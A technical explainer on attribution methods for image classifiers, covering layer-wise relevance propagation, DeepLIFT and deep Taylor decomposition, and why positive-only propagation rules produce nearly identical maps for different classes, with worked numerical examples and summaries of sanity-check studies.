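In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the logit with respect to the output aⱼ of unit j, and suppose the unit's relevance is aⱼgⱼ. This is true of the units that feed directly into the logit. The basic rule then sends input i the amount

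aᵢwᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · gⱼ

If the unit is active, aⱼ equals zⱼ and the ratio is 1. If it is inactive, aⱼ and the ratio are both 0. The ratio is therefore the ReLU mask, and summing the amounts from all units gives aᵢ times the logit's derivative with respect to aᵢ. The same step applies at every layer down to the input.

In the cat-and-dog network, hidden units A, B and C receive 6, 0 and −1 points of the cat logit. Unit A passes 4 and 2 to the two inputs, and unit C passes −2 and 1, so the inputs total (2, 3), the same as gradient × input. The z-plus rule gives all 5 points to A and produces (3.33, 1.67), which reverses the inputs' ranking.

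Sarpong and Commey state the connection for the ε rule on ReLU networks without biases. When ε is not negligible, the ratio for an active unit becomes zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε). This softens the mask, so the two methods no longer agree exactly.

The condition on biases depends on how the software treats them. If it includes the bias in zⱼ and doesn't redistribute the bias's share, the ratio is still the ReLU mask and the equality holds, but the input scores don't add up to the logit. If the software divides that share among the inputs, the scores add up to the logit but generally differ from gradient × input.

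The activation function matters too. If a unit uses tanh, an S-shaped function, and its input zⱼ is 2, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 0.48, but the derivative is only 0.07.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with finite differences. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, such as a black or blurred image, and records how much each unit changes between the two. If a ReLU's input changes by Δz and its output by Δa, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the backward signal by Δa/Δz instead of the mask. Linear layers use their ordinary weights. At the input layer, multiplying the signal by the difference between the input and the reference gives scores that add up to the difference between the network's two outputs.

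This avoids two of the gradient × input problems from the first section. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 and a reference of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, so x scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the ratio is 0.1/10.1 and the score is 0.1, whereas gradient × input gives 10.1.

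Both examples have a bias, and without one the advantage can disappear. In a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero reference, every unit is 0 on the reference. Then Δa/Δz equals a/z, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores as basic LRP and gradient × input. The other ReLU rule in DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately, so its scores can still differ.

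### Deep Taylor decomposition

The first LRP rules came mostly from trial and intuition. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive them from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its value and slopes at a nearby point. They choose a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0. The score of input i is the slope of f at x̃ with respect to that input, multiplied by xᵢ − x̃ᵢ. In their illustration, x is a photograph of a building and x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred, so x − x̃ contains only the building.

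Finding a good root for an entire network is hard, so deep Taylor decomposition expands the relevance of one unit at a time. It finds a root by moving the unit's inputs from their actual values along a straight line until the unit's value reaches zero. If the line has direction v, input i receives the fraction wᵢvᵢ / Σₖwₖvₖ of the relevance, so the direction determines the rule.

For the unit with inputs (2, 1, 3) and weights (3, 3, −2), four directions give:

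| How the inputs move | Rule | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shrink towards zero at the same rate | basic | (0, 0, 0) | (6, 3, −6) |
| Inputs with positive weights shrink twice as fast | γ = 1 | (1, 0.5, 2.25) | (3, 1.5, −1.5) |
| Only inputs with positive weights shrink | z-plus | (1.33, 0.67, 3) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Straight to the nearest root | w² | (1.59, 0.59, 3.27) | (1.23, 1.23, 0.55) |

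Each row is an exact expansion of the same unit, and the scores in each row total 3. The w² rule gives x₃ a positive score despite its negative weight, because the nearest root has a larger x₃. The sign of x₃'s score therefore depends on the root.

Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice of rule by considering which inputs each layer can receive. They use z-plus for hidden layers that follow a ReLU, because those layers can't receive negative inputs and the z-plus root is never negative. For the first layer they use w² or a rule that keeps the root within the range of valid pixel values. The basic and γ roots in the table aren't negative either, so this doesn't narrow the choice to one rule.

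Deep Taylor decomposition works on deep networks without extra training by assuming that each unit's relevance is its activation times a positive factor that stays roughly constant near the input. In tests on networks that detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9, the relevance in the deep Taylor maps added up to the network's output, while expanding the whole network around its nearest root left a large part of the output unaccounted for. This is weak evidence for the explanations, because the rules conserve relevance by construction.

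### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this derivation cannot justify the rules. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is guaranteed to be accurate only if the root is in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region where the root must lie. The rules used in practice do not ensure that the root stays inside that region.

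They checked this on a network with three layers, ten units per layer and random weights. For 1,000 inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the roots chosen by four rules. Every rule chose some roots where the gradient was different, so those roots must lie in a different region from the input. At some roots, the network's output was the same as at the input, so those roots could not explain the output. One small untrained network is enough to disprove a guarantee, but it does not show how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers.

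Montavon and colleagues also require biases to be zero or negative, so that the origin is always a root. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if the biases are strictly negative, the gradient at the origin is also zero, so an expansion there explains nothing.

Their main result is that if the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole layer-by-layer calculation reduces to the true gradient multiplied by x − x̃. With a root of zero, this becomes gradient × input. Montavon and colleagues had hoped for an explanation more stable than the gradient.

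If the roots move with the input, the method can produce almost any result. Suppose a unit's relevance is w(a − ã), and the root ã moves by s whenever the activation a moves by 1. The expansion in the layer below uses the derivative of this relevance, which is w(1 − s). This derivative is w when s = 0, zero when s = 1, and −2w when s = 3. All of these values are consistent with the theory, because it puts hardly any limits on how the root moves.

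This refutes the claim that Deep Taylor decomposition shows the rules to be correct, but it does not prove that a particular z-plus map is wrong. The practical rules treat the factor from the layer above as constant, so they never compute the derivative of a moving root. Researchers can still test these rules because they are definite procedures, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP that advises users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". That advice helps users choose a plausible explanation, but not necessarily a faithful one.

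Sixt and Landgraf also responded to Arras and others, who had tested z-plus on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. The maps highlighted the objects in the questions well, and Arras and others suggested that insensitivity to later layers might be a problem only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. The map for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", looked the same as the map for the right answer. Changing the question changed the map, because this network combines the question with the image features partway through, which alters the activations in the forward pass. The maps could therefore highlight the right object without explaining the choice of answer.

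Some LRP researchers, including Achtibat and colleagues, still treat Deep Taylor decomposition as LRP's mathematical foundation. *Playing the Network Backward* gives a different account, in which two players move backward through the network and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The αβ scores then measure how often the players' paths reach each input, with opposite signs for the two players. This account covers the general αβ rule, which Deep Taylor decomposition does not. But changing the rules of the game also produces the true gradient and several new methods, so the framework is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing between them.

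### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and others criticized gradient explanations for a different reason, which applies even to linear models. Suppose a model estimates a signal y from two inputs, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where n is unrelated noise. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly. The gradient is also (1, −1), so x₂ appears as important as x₁, although x₂ contains no information about y and only cancels the noise. With y = 1 and n = 5, gradient × input assigns 6 to x₁ and −5 to x₂.

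Kindermans and others therefore estimate the direction in which the signal changes the inputs. Sixt and colleagues give the formula as

a = Cov · w / (wᵀ · Cov · w)

where w is the unit's weight vector and Cov is the covariance matrix of its inputs, which records how they vary together across the data. If y and n are independent with variance 1, the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by w gives (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and so a = (1, 0), the correct signal direction.

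PatternNet uses a in place of w in the backward pass. PatternAttribution uses the elementwise product of w and a, whose entries always sum to 1, so it conserves relevance. It is also the Deep Taylor rule with direction a, which means it learns its root points from data.

The patterns describe the data as well as the network. Suppose there is a third input, x₃ = y, with weight 0. Then a = (1, 0, 1), and PatternNet highlights x₃, which the model ignores. PatternAttribution avoids this by multiplying the pattern by the weights. But both methods still give x₂ a score of 0, even though raising x₂ alone by 1 lowers the output by 1. If x₂ came from a sensor that later broke, the output would be wrong, and neither map would have shown that the output depended on x₂. The argument also covers only a single linear model, and extending it to a deep network means assuming that explanations of separate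 layers combine into an explanation of the whole.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT lack implementation invariance. They compare f, the network from their counterexample to guided backpropagation, with another network, g:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output everywhere, so their scores should match. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference where a method needs one, the scores are:

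| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Basic LRP, inputs share the bias's portion | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Basic LRP, bias keeps its portion | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Network f subtracts x₂ before applying the final threshold, so both inputs share the effect of the bias. In network g, the bias applies to x₁ alone. The last row is the same for both networks because basic LRP equals gradient × input in that case. The objection to the basic rule therefore depends on how the software handles biases.

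Sundararajan and colleagues say the problem arises because finite differences don't obey the chain rule. But the formula they print has only one intermediate value, so the differences cancel and the rule holds. The rule fails when a unit has several inputs, because a finite change in its output can be divided among them in more than one way. They also cite a theorem that only methods that add up true gradients along a path from a baseline to the input can satisfy implementation invariance, linearity and completeness and always give irrelevant inputs a score of zero.

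If the scores are supposed to describe how the output depends on the inputs, giving f and g different scores is a fault, because the two networks respond identically to every change in x₁ and x₂. No experiment on the inputs could show that (1.5, −0.5) suits one and (2, −1) suits the other. Training might also produce either network by chance.

Someone who wants to explain the mechanism has a better reason to accept different scores for f and g, because they reach their outputs by different steps. An engineer who plans to remove a hidden unit needs to know which steps the network uses. Scores for hidden units should reflect those steps, and the engineer can test the scores by removing the units. The engineer can learn little about the steps from two numbers at the input.

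The network's mechanism also doesn't justify every difference. Suppose a network receives non-negative inputs and computes x₁ by using one hidden unit for x₁ + x₂ and subtracting another for x₂. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and the basic rule gives (1, 0). The z-plus rule gives (0.5, 0.5), although x₂ never affects the output. The network adds x₂ in one unit and removes it through the other, but the z-plus rule counts only the addition.

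## Why positive-only rules lose track of the output

On a deep network, the z-plus rule gives nearly the same map for every class. Sixt and colleagues compared its VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a single picture. After they scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was only 0.000371. They explain this with a theorem about long products of matrices that have no negative entries.

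### Relevance as a product of matrices

For a given image, the z-plus rule at one layer is a matrix Z with a column for each unit and a row for each of the layer's inputs. A column contains the fractions in which its unit divides relevance among the inputs. The fractions are never negative, and they sum to 1 if the unit has any positive contributions. With the layers numbered from the input upward, the complete map is

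R = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

The starting vector v contains the logit of the explained class and zeros for all other classes. The image affects the map through the matrices, which depend on the activations, but the choice of class affects it only through v.

A matrix has rank one if all its columns lie along the same line. Multiplying any vector by it gives a multiple of one fixed vector c. If the product of the Z matrices is close to rank one, every class gets the same map at a different scale. Most software rescales maps before displaying them. Under a conserving rule, the scale is the logit, so whole maps sometimes changed only in sign in the randomization tests.

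Suppose each layer has two units and uses the same matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). The relevance starts entirely on the first unit for "cat" and entirely on the second for "dog".

| Layers | Cat map | Dog map | Difference in each score | Angle between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 90° |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | 33° |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 | 10° |
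| 5 | (0.4300, 0.5700) | (0.4275, 0.5725) | 0.0024 | 0.3° |
| 10 | (0.4286, 0.5714) | (0.4286, 0.5714) | 0.000006 | 0.0007° |

Both units send at least 30% of their relevance to the first input and at least 40% to the second, so 70% of it goes to the same inputs whichever unit it came from. Only the other 30% depends on the class. Each further layer keeps 30% of that difference, so after n layers it is 0.3ⁿ.

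Excitation backpropagation, which uses the same rule, treats the fractions as probabilities. A walker starts at the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time, picking an input at random according to the fractions. The map shows the walker's probability of ending at each pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* describes this as a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current position. After many steps, the walker's position usually depends very little on where it started.

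### The shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues give a geometric argument for real networks, whose layers have different matrices. The columns of Z₁, the matrix of the layer nearest the input, define a cone of possible maps. Each column of Z₁Z₂ is a sum of non-negative multiples of those columns, so the columns of Z₁Z₂ define a second cone inside the first. Multiplying by Z₃ gives a third cone inside the second, and so on. If the cones shrink to a single line, every class has the same map. The lower layers determine the line's direction, and each layer closer to the output has less influence on it.

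The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit and their sizes to stay bounded. It excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only when they have no non-zero entry in the same row, which for the z-plus rule means that two units send no relevance to a common input. The proof tracks the largest angle between the product's columns, which can never grow. Sixt and colleagues argue that this angle can stay above zero only in the excluded cases.

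The proof has a gap because it treats every column of the product as having length 1, whereas longer columns count for more when columns are added. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) meets the theorem's stated conditions, but repeated multiplication by it leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) towards (1, 1), so the two never approach the same direction. The gap doesn't affect the result for the z-plus rule. The columns of that rule's matrices sum to 1, so none can outgrow the others, and the overlap argument from the two-unit example applies directly.

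A theorem about infinitely many layers doesn't show how fast convergence happens in a network with 16. Sixt and colleagues simulated this with random matrices that had the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as acting at one position. Products of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

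Convolutions often break the condition about right angles, since units at distant positions have no inputs in common. With 1 × 1 filters, different positions never share an input, so the product converges separately at each position. The balance between channels at each position becomes fixed, but the total relevance there can still depend on the class. Each layer of 3 × 3 filters spreads relevance by one position in each direction. On a 7 × 7 feature map, three such layers are enough for any two positions to share an input, while a 224 × 224 map would need 112. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect slower convergence across a whole image than in fully connected layers, but they still found considerable convergence in ResNet-50, whose last feature maps are 7 × 7.

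### What negative entries change

The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates every vector by 53 degrees. Two vectors that start at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), stay at right angles after any number of layers, so the class information is preserved. Changing −0.8 to 0.8 makes every entry positive. The angle between (1, 0) and (0, 1) then shrinks to 16 degrees after one layer and 2 degrees after two, so the class information is no longer preserved.

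Negative entries don't always prevent this convergence, though. Multiplying twice by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) takes (1, 0) to (5, −4) and (0, 1) to (−4, 5). These are nearly the same pattern with the signs reversed, and further multiplications make the match closer. The theorem shows that non-negative rules converge, but each signed rule needs its own analysis or a test.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ rule has negative fractions, but Sixt and colleagues found that it still converges in practice. One likely reason is that a wide layer divides relevance among so many inputs that most differences average out, even when the rule enlarges some of the scores. In their simulations, chains that gave the negative part a weight below 4 still converged, which led them to test the unusual setting of α = 5 and β = 4.

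PatternNet instead converges because its covariance matrix turns each unit's weights towards the direction in which the unit's inputs vary most. This happens to all units in a layer, so their patterns resemble one another. In almost all of the VGG-16 pattern matrices, the strongest direction was more than six times as strong as the next. Sixt and colleagues note that this may even be desirable in a method meant to recover the signal in the data. They could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, and their argument for it relies on measurements from a single set of patterns.

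### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues used the same three networks and 200 images as in their randomization tests. The smallest network, trained on CIFAR-10, has four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

The random-logit test uses SSIM to compare a map for the correct class with a map for a randomly chosen logit. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This test avoids a complication of weight randomization, because the network stays the same and only the starting vector changes. The other methods' lower scores suggest that the network's response to the image differs between the two classes.

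To find out where in the network the maps become alike, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence, or CSC. They replace the relevance at one layer with random numbers from a normal distribution and send these down to the input by the usual rule. They repeat this with a different random vector and, at every layer on the way down, compute the cosine of the angle between the two results a and b:

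aᵀb / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

If the product of the matrices in between has rank one, the results lie on the same line and their cosine is 1, or −1 if they point in opposite directions. Sixt and colleagues used five random vectors per image, or 1,000 in total. They did this instead of measuring the product's rank directly because the full matrices are large and analysing them takes a lot of computation.

Every modified rule tested except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached a CSC of at least 0.99, an angle of at most about 8 degrees. The z-plus rule and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge, and PatternAttribution was slower. Convergence required little depth. Even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median CSC for the z-plus rule was within a millionth of 1, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. The αβ rule with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy, and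 it still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

In convolutional layers, CSC compares the channels at each position separately and takes the median. A value near 1 therefore means the pattern at each position is fixed, but the amount of relevance could still shift between parts of the image. The random-logit test covers this possibility because it compares complete maps.

### How DeepLIFT escapes

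DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other. Positive relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes negative, and negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. Leaving out the masks that DeepLIFT also applies, two layers of the rotation matrix give:

| | Cat, starting from (1, 0) | Dog, starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
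| Positive relevance | (0.36, 0.96) | (0, 0.36) |
| Negative relevance | (−0.64, 0) | (−0.96, −0.64) |
| Sum | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.96, −0.28) |
| Sum of absolute values | (1.00, 0.96) | (0.96, 1.00) |

The sums are still at right angles, but the sums of absolute values are only 2 degrees apart, because ignoring the signs amounts to using a non-negative matrix. The class information is in the cancellation between positive and negative relevance.

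*Playing the Network Backward* proves a similar result for the true gradient of a ReLU network. In its two-player game, the gradient at each input is the difference between the players' totals, which are both non-negative. Excitation backpropagation is a version of this game with no opponent, so there is no second total to subtract.

To check that the mixing matters, Sixt and colleagues built an ablated version of DeepLIFT that sends positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The positive part is then a product of non-negative matrices. The negative part also converges, since the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. In the example, which starts with only positive relevance, this version gives (0.36, 0.96) for the cat and (0, 0.36) for the dog after two layers. These vectors are 21 degrees apart,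 and after ten layers they are about 4 degrees apart. On the trained networks, the ablated version converged as fast as the z-plus rule, apart from numerical problems in the first layers of ResNet-50.

This is good evidence for the explanation, because the ablation changes one part of the method and produces the predicted failure. It doesn't show that DeepLIFT's scores are correct, because the basic rule also avoids this failure, and in a ReLU network that rule is gradient × input and has all of that method's problems.

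### A different failure from guided backpropagation's

Guided backpropagation also gives similar maps for every class, but the theorem does not apply to it. Under the z-plus rule, the image determines the matrices, and the map is a linear function of v. Guided backpropagation removes different signals for different classes, so no single matrix describes its backward pass. Its maps are similar because, as Nie and colleagues showed, they partly reconstruct the image.

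Discarding signs contributes to both failures. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested this on VGG-16 in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, comparing three positive-only rules with versions that let negative signals through. They measured the correlation between edge directions in the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes.

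Another test was a pointing game on photographs with several kinds of object. A method scores a hit if the brightest point in a class's map falls on an object of that class. A restricted version uses the top class's map for every object in the photograph. A method whose maps depend on the class should do much worse in the restricted version.

| Rule | Correlation between classes | Hits, normal game (%) | Hits, restricted game (%) |
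|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| True gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad with absolute threshold | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| z-plus | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Basic LRP | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |

Letting negative signals through lowered the correlation in all three pairs. Even so, the true gradient lost only 7.6 points in the restricted game, while Grad-CAM lost 25.2 (from 74.1 to 48.9). Khakzar and colleagues observed that gradient maps still looked alike for many images. Keeping the signs avoids one way of losing information about the class, but a person still may not be able to see the class in the map.

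Khakzar and colleagues' work on Grad-CAM also shows that explanations for different classes can become similar without a long product. Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes had a correlation of 0.03. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they discarded signs at only the last convolutional layer, by taking absolute values before adding up its feature maps.

### Composite LRP

Composite LRP uses the basic rule in fully connected layers and the αβ rule in convolutional layers. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that its maps do change with the network's weights. CSC stayed low through the fully connected layers and started to rise where the αβ rule began to apply. By then the relevance of different regions could already depend on the class, but the convolutional layers produced much the same details within each region.

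A composite map might therefore correctly brighten the cat and darken the dog for the class "cat", but it would be less reliable for finding out whether the network used the cat's stripes or its ears. Guided Grad-CAM has a similar limitation, with one part of the method choosing the region and another drawing the details.

Composite LRP helps ResNet-50 less, because the network has only one fully connected layer. Below that layer, global average pooling gives every position in the last feature map the same backward signal. The 3 × 3 convolutions that the signal reaches next cover much of the 7 × 7 map. Sixt and colleagues concluded that composite LRP does not solve the problem for ResNet-50.

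### Contrastive repairs

*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), a thesis that presents contrastive LRP, reports that ordinary LRP maps for a network's top three predictions do not depend on the class. Contrastive LRP makes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes. It scales both maps to the same total, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps only the positive differences.

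Subtraction removes the pattern that the maps share, so the remainder can look very different for different classes, but subtraction cannot restore what the earlier multiplications removed. In the two-unit example, only 0.0024 remains after five layers, and rescaling that for display also enlarges any numerical error. Sixt and colleagues say that the result resembles their nearly empty difference map for the cat and the spaniel, and that the convergence problem remains.

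The differences between maps can converge too. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and each layer applies a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Before any layers, A minus B is (1, −1, 0) and B minus C is (0, 1, −1). After four layers, both are approximately (0.031, 0, −0.031). Subtraction removes the most persistent pattern and leaves the next most persistent one, which is the same for both comparisons.

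Contrastive excitation backpropagation calculates the usual fractions for the chosen class at the final fully connected layer, calculates them again with all the weights' signs reversed, and subtracts the second result from the first. This adds negative relevance at the layer where the classes differ most directly. Sixt and colleagues agree that it improves class sensitivity, but they expect the maps to become alike again in a network with more fully connected layers below that one.

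*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) starts from the derivatives of the chosen class's probability with respect to all the logits. It does this because ordinary LRP gives an input a high score for two classes if it contributes strongly to both, even if it doesn't help distinguish them. If the class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the starting relevance for the first class is (0.21, −0.14, −0.07). These numbers always sum to zero, so under a conserving rule the shared pattern cancels exactly, but the lower layers still shrink whatever is left.

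In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compare the scores that different classes give each pixel. They keep a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. They apply this method to gradient × input and to LRP. On a VGG-19 network, their gradient × input maps became almost blank when they randomized any layer.

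That result is partly built into the comparison. With 1,000 classes and unrelated random scores, the chosen class has the highest or lowest score at only about two pixels in 1,000. The comparison would also be of little use for maps that have fully converged under the z-plus rule. The class with the largest logit would have the highest score at every pixel and keep its whole map, and the other classes would get blank maps.

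*CASE* makes the comparison earlier, by removing the parts of a class's gradient that are shared with classes the network often confuses with that class. It uses a Grad-CAM-style method that works from internal feature maps, so no long chain of positive-only layers follows to undo the separation.

### Newer analyses and rules

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* also treats LRP as a product of matrices whose columns sum to 1. It proves that the αβ rule's scores have limits that don't depend on the size of the network's weights. Under the z-plus rule, for example, each input's share of the output is always between 0 and 1. The corresponding limit for the gradient grows with the weights of every layer. According to the paper, this difference explains LRP's low sensitivity to randomized weights.

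The limits restrict the size of the scores but not their pattern. If each unit passed all its relevance to one input, different for each unit, the scores would stay between 0 and 1, but the cat and dog maps would remain at right angles. The shrinking cone better explains why the maps look alike.

The paper's experiments measure how quickly averages of maps converge when the same image is altered repeatedly. On ResNet-50, two averages from separate sets of 25 noisy copies were typically 447 times as far apart for the squared gradient as for the z-plus rule. After the averages were scaled to equal length, the ratio was 2.2, so most of the z-plus rule's advantage came from the scale of the maps. For the αβ rule with α = 2, the scaled ratio was 1.0. Fast convergence saves computing time, but maps that hardly depend on the class can also converge quickly, and the experiments did not compare classes.

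*Playing the Network Backward* suggests looking at complete paths through the network instead of only where they end. It measures the difference between two sets of paths with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the paths have identical probabilities and 1 if the sets share no path. In its tests, as a network was randomized from the output downward, the distance rose from the first layer onward and levelled off near the value for a fully random network. The maps changed less. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from attention layers, the maps from the αβ rule with α = 2 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring sign, after full randomization, the highest of all the methods tested.

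Paths can differ completely and still end in the same places. In the two-unit example, cat and dog paths start at different units, so no path belongs to both. The Hellinger distance is therefore 1 at every depth, even as the two maps become identical. The path measure shows that the calculation depends on the weights, but that doesn't help someone who sees only the map. The paper accepts that the maps still fail.

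Its new versions of the αβ rule were slightly more sensitive to the weights than the original. They also placed more relevance on the labelled object, with a localization score on ViT-B/16 of 0.711 against 0.644 for the best existing method. A map can score well on this test, as on others with one prominent object, without depending on the class.

The most direct evidence about newer rules comes from *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026), which derives LRP rules from an optimization problem. Among all the ways of sending relevance down that conserve it, the optimization selects the one whose fractions match a reference calculated in the forward pass, so the choice of reference determines the rule.

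One of the new rules splits each unit's relevance between the inputs that raised its activation and those that lowered it. The more active a unit is compared with the rest of its layer, the larger the share it sends to the inputs that raised it. The rest goes to the inputs that lowered it, also as positive relevance. The fractions of relevance sent to the inputs are therefore all non-negative and sum to 1, which is the case the rank-one theorem describes.

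Gibaru and Nyiri compared rules on VGG-16 and found that all except the basic one ranked the pixels almost the same way for two different classes. They attribute this to the class entering only through the output layer. That is also true of the basic rule, so it can't be the whole reason. The basic rule's signed fractions keep more of the difference between classes from the output back to the pixels, but they also make the rule less stable. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the image changed the basic rule's map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

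## When occlusion tests and randomization tests disagree

Guided backpropagation and many versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomize a network's upper layers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants nevertheless clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on an occlusion test, which hides parts of an image and measures how far the class score falls. Those three methods look much better under randomization.

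Binder and colleagues used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and averaged the results over the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each map, they found the 30 square regions with the highest average score and replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy of the photograph. A map was rated better if the class's probability fell faster. They ran the test with squares 8 and 15 pixels wide. Thirty of the larger squares cover at most 13% of a 224 × 224 image.

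ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 give the clearer evidence about guided backpropagation, because EfficientNet-B0 has no ReLUs and the guided rule has no standard form there.

Binder and colleagues give three reasons for not ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

The first reason concerns SSIM, the similarity index used to compare maps before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance between two maps can't be negative and their means are fixed, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so their SSIM is at most c₂/(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂), which is close to zero unless the variances are tiny.

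Suppose a method's maps before and after the weights change share a pattern with variance 1, and each map also has its own unrelated noise with variance v. If the means are equal and the constants in SSIM are negligible, the SSIM between the maps is 1/(1 + v). It falls from 1 without noise to 0.1 when v = 9, although the method is no more sensitive to the weights.

Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps scaled to an average squared score of 1. That difference is 2 for unrelated maps with mean zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2.

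The word "noise" can mislead here because a gradient is not random. Computing it twice for the same network and image gives the same map, and two different networks have different derivatives. A useful control would be to keep the network fixed and change the image imperceptibly. If the map changes as much as it does when the weights are randomized, we can learn little about the weights from its low similarity score.

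Noise can make an insensitive method look sensitive, but it can't make a map stay the same when the weights change. The argument therefore undermines the gradient's high rank but not guided backpropagation's low one.

### What survives random upper layers

The second reason is that a correct explanation should keep some of its pattern when only the upper layers change. We can write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g is the upper part, which the test randomizes. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so the pixel should score near zero before and after randomization.

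Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12 with five different random seeds. In LRP maps, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible. Many of the same areas stood out when the researchers explained the layer 12 activations directly, without using a class.

Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Take a set L of large activations and a set S of small ones, where every activation in L is at least K times every activation in S. Give them all random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each set's weighted sum is then also normal with mean zero, and the ratio of the two sums follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If the sum for L is positive, the probability that the sum for S is at least as large is no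 more than

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(|L|/|S|))

where |L| and |S| are the numbers of units in the two sets.

In the cat-and-dog network, hidden unit A outputs 3 and C outputs 1. With K = 3 and one unit in each set, the probability that C contributes more than A is about 10%. Unit B is inactive, so it contributes nothing whatever its weight. The bound is weaker when there are many small activations. With K = 10, the bound is 3% when the sets are of equal size, but 25% when there are 100 times as many small activations as large ones. Binder and colleagues put measured activations from their three networks into the formula and got mostly low probabilities.

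The step from activations to maps relies on a proof for inputs that feed only one unit. Given two positive contributions to that unit, gradient × input, the αβ rule and Shapley values (which share an output among inputs by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added) all give the larger contribution a score at least as large in magnitude as the smaller one's. Real inputs feed many units, so the proof covers a simpler case than the maps do.

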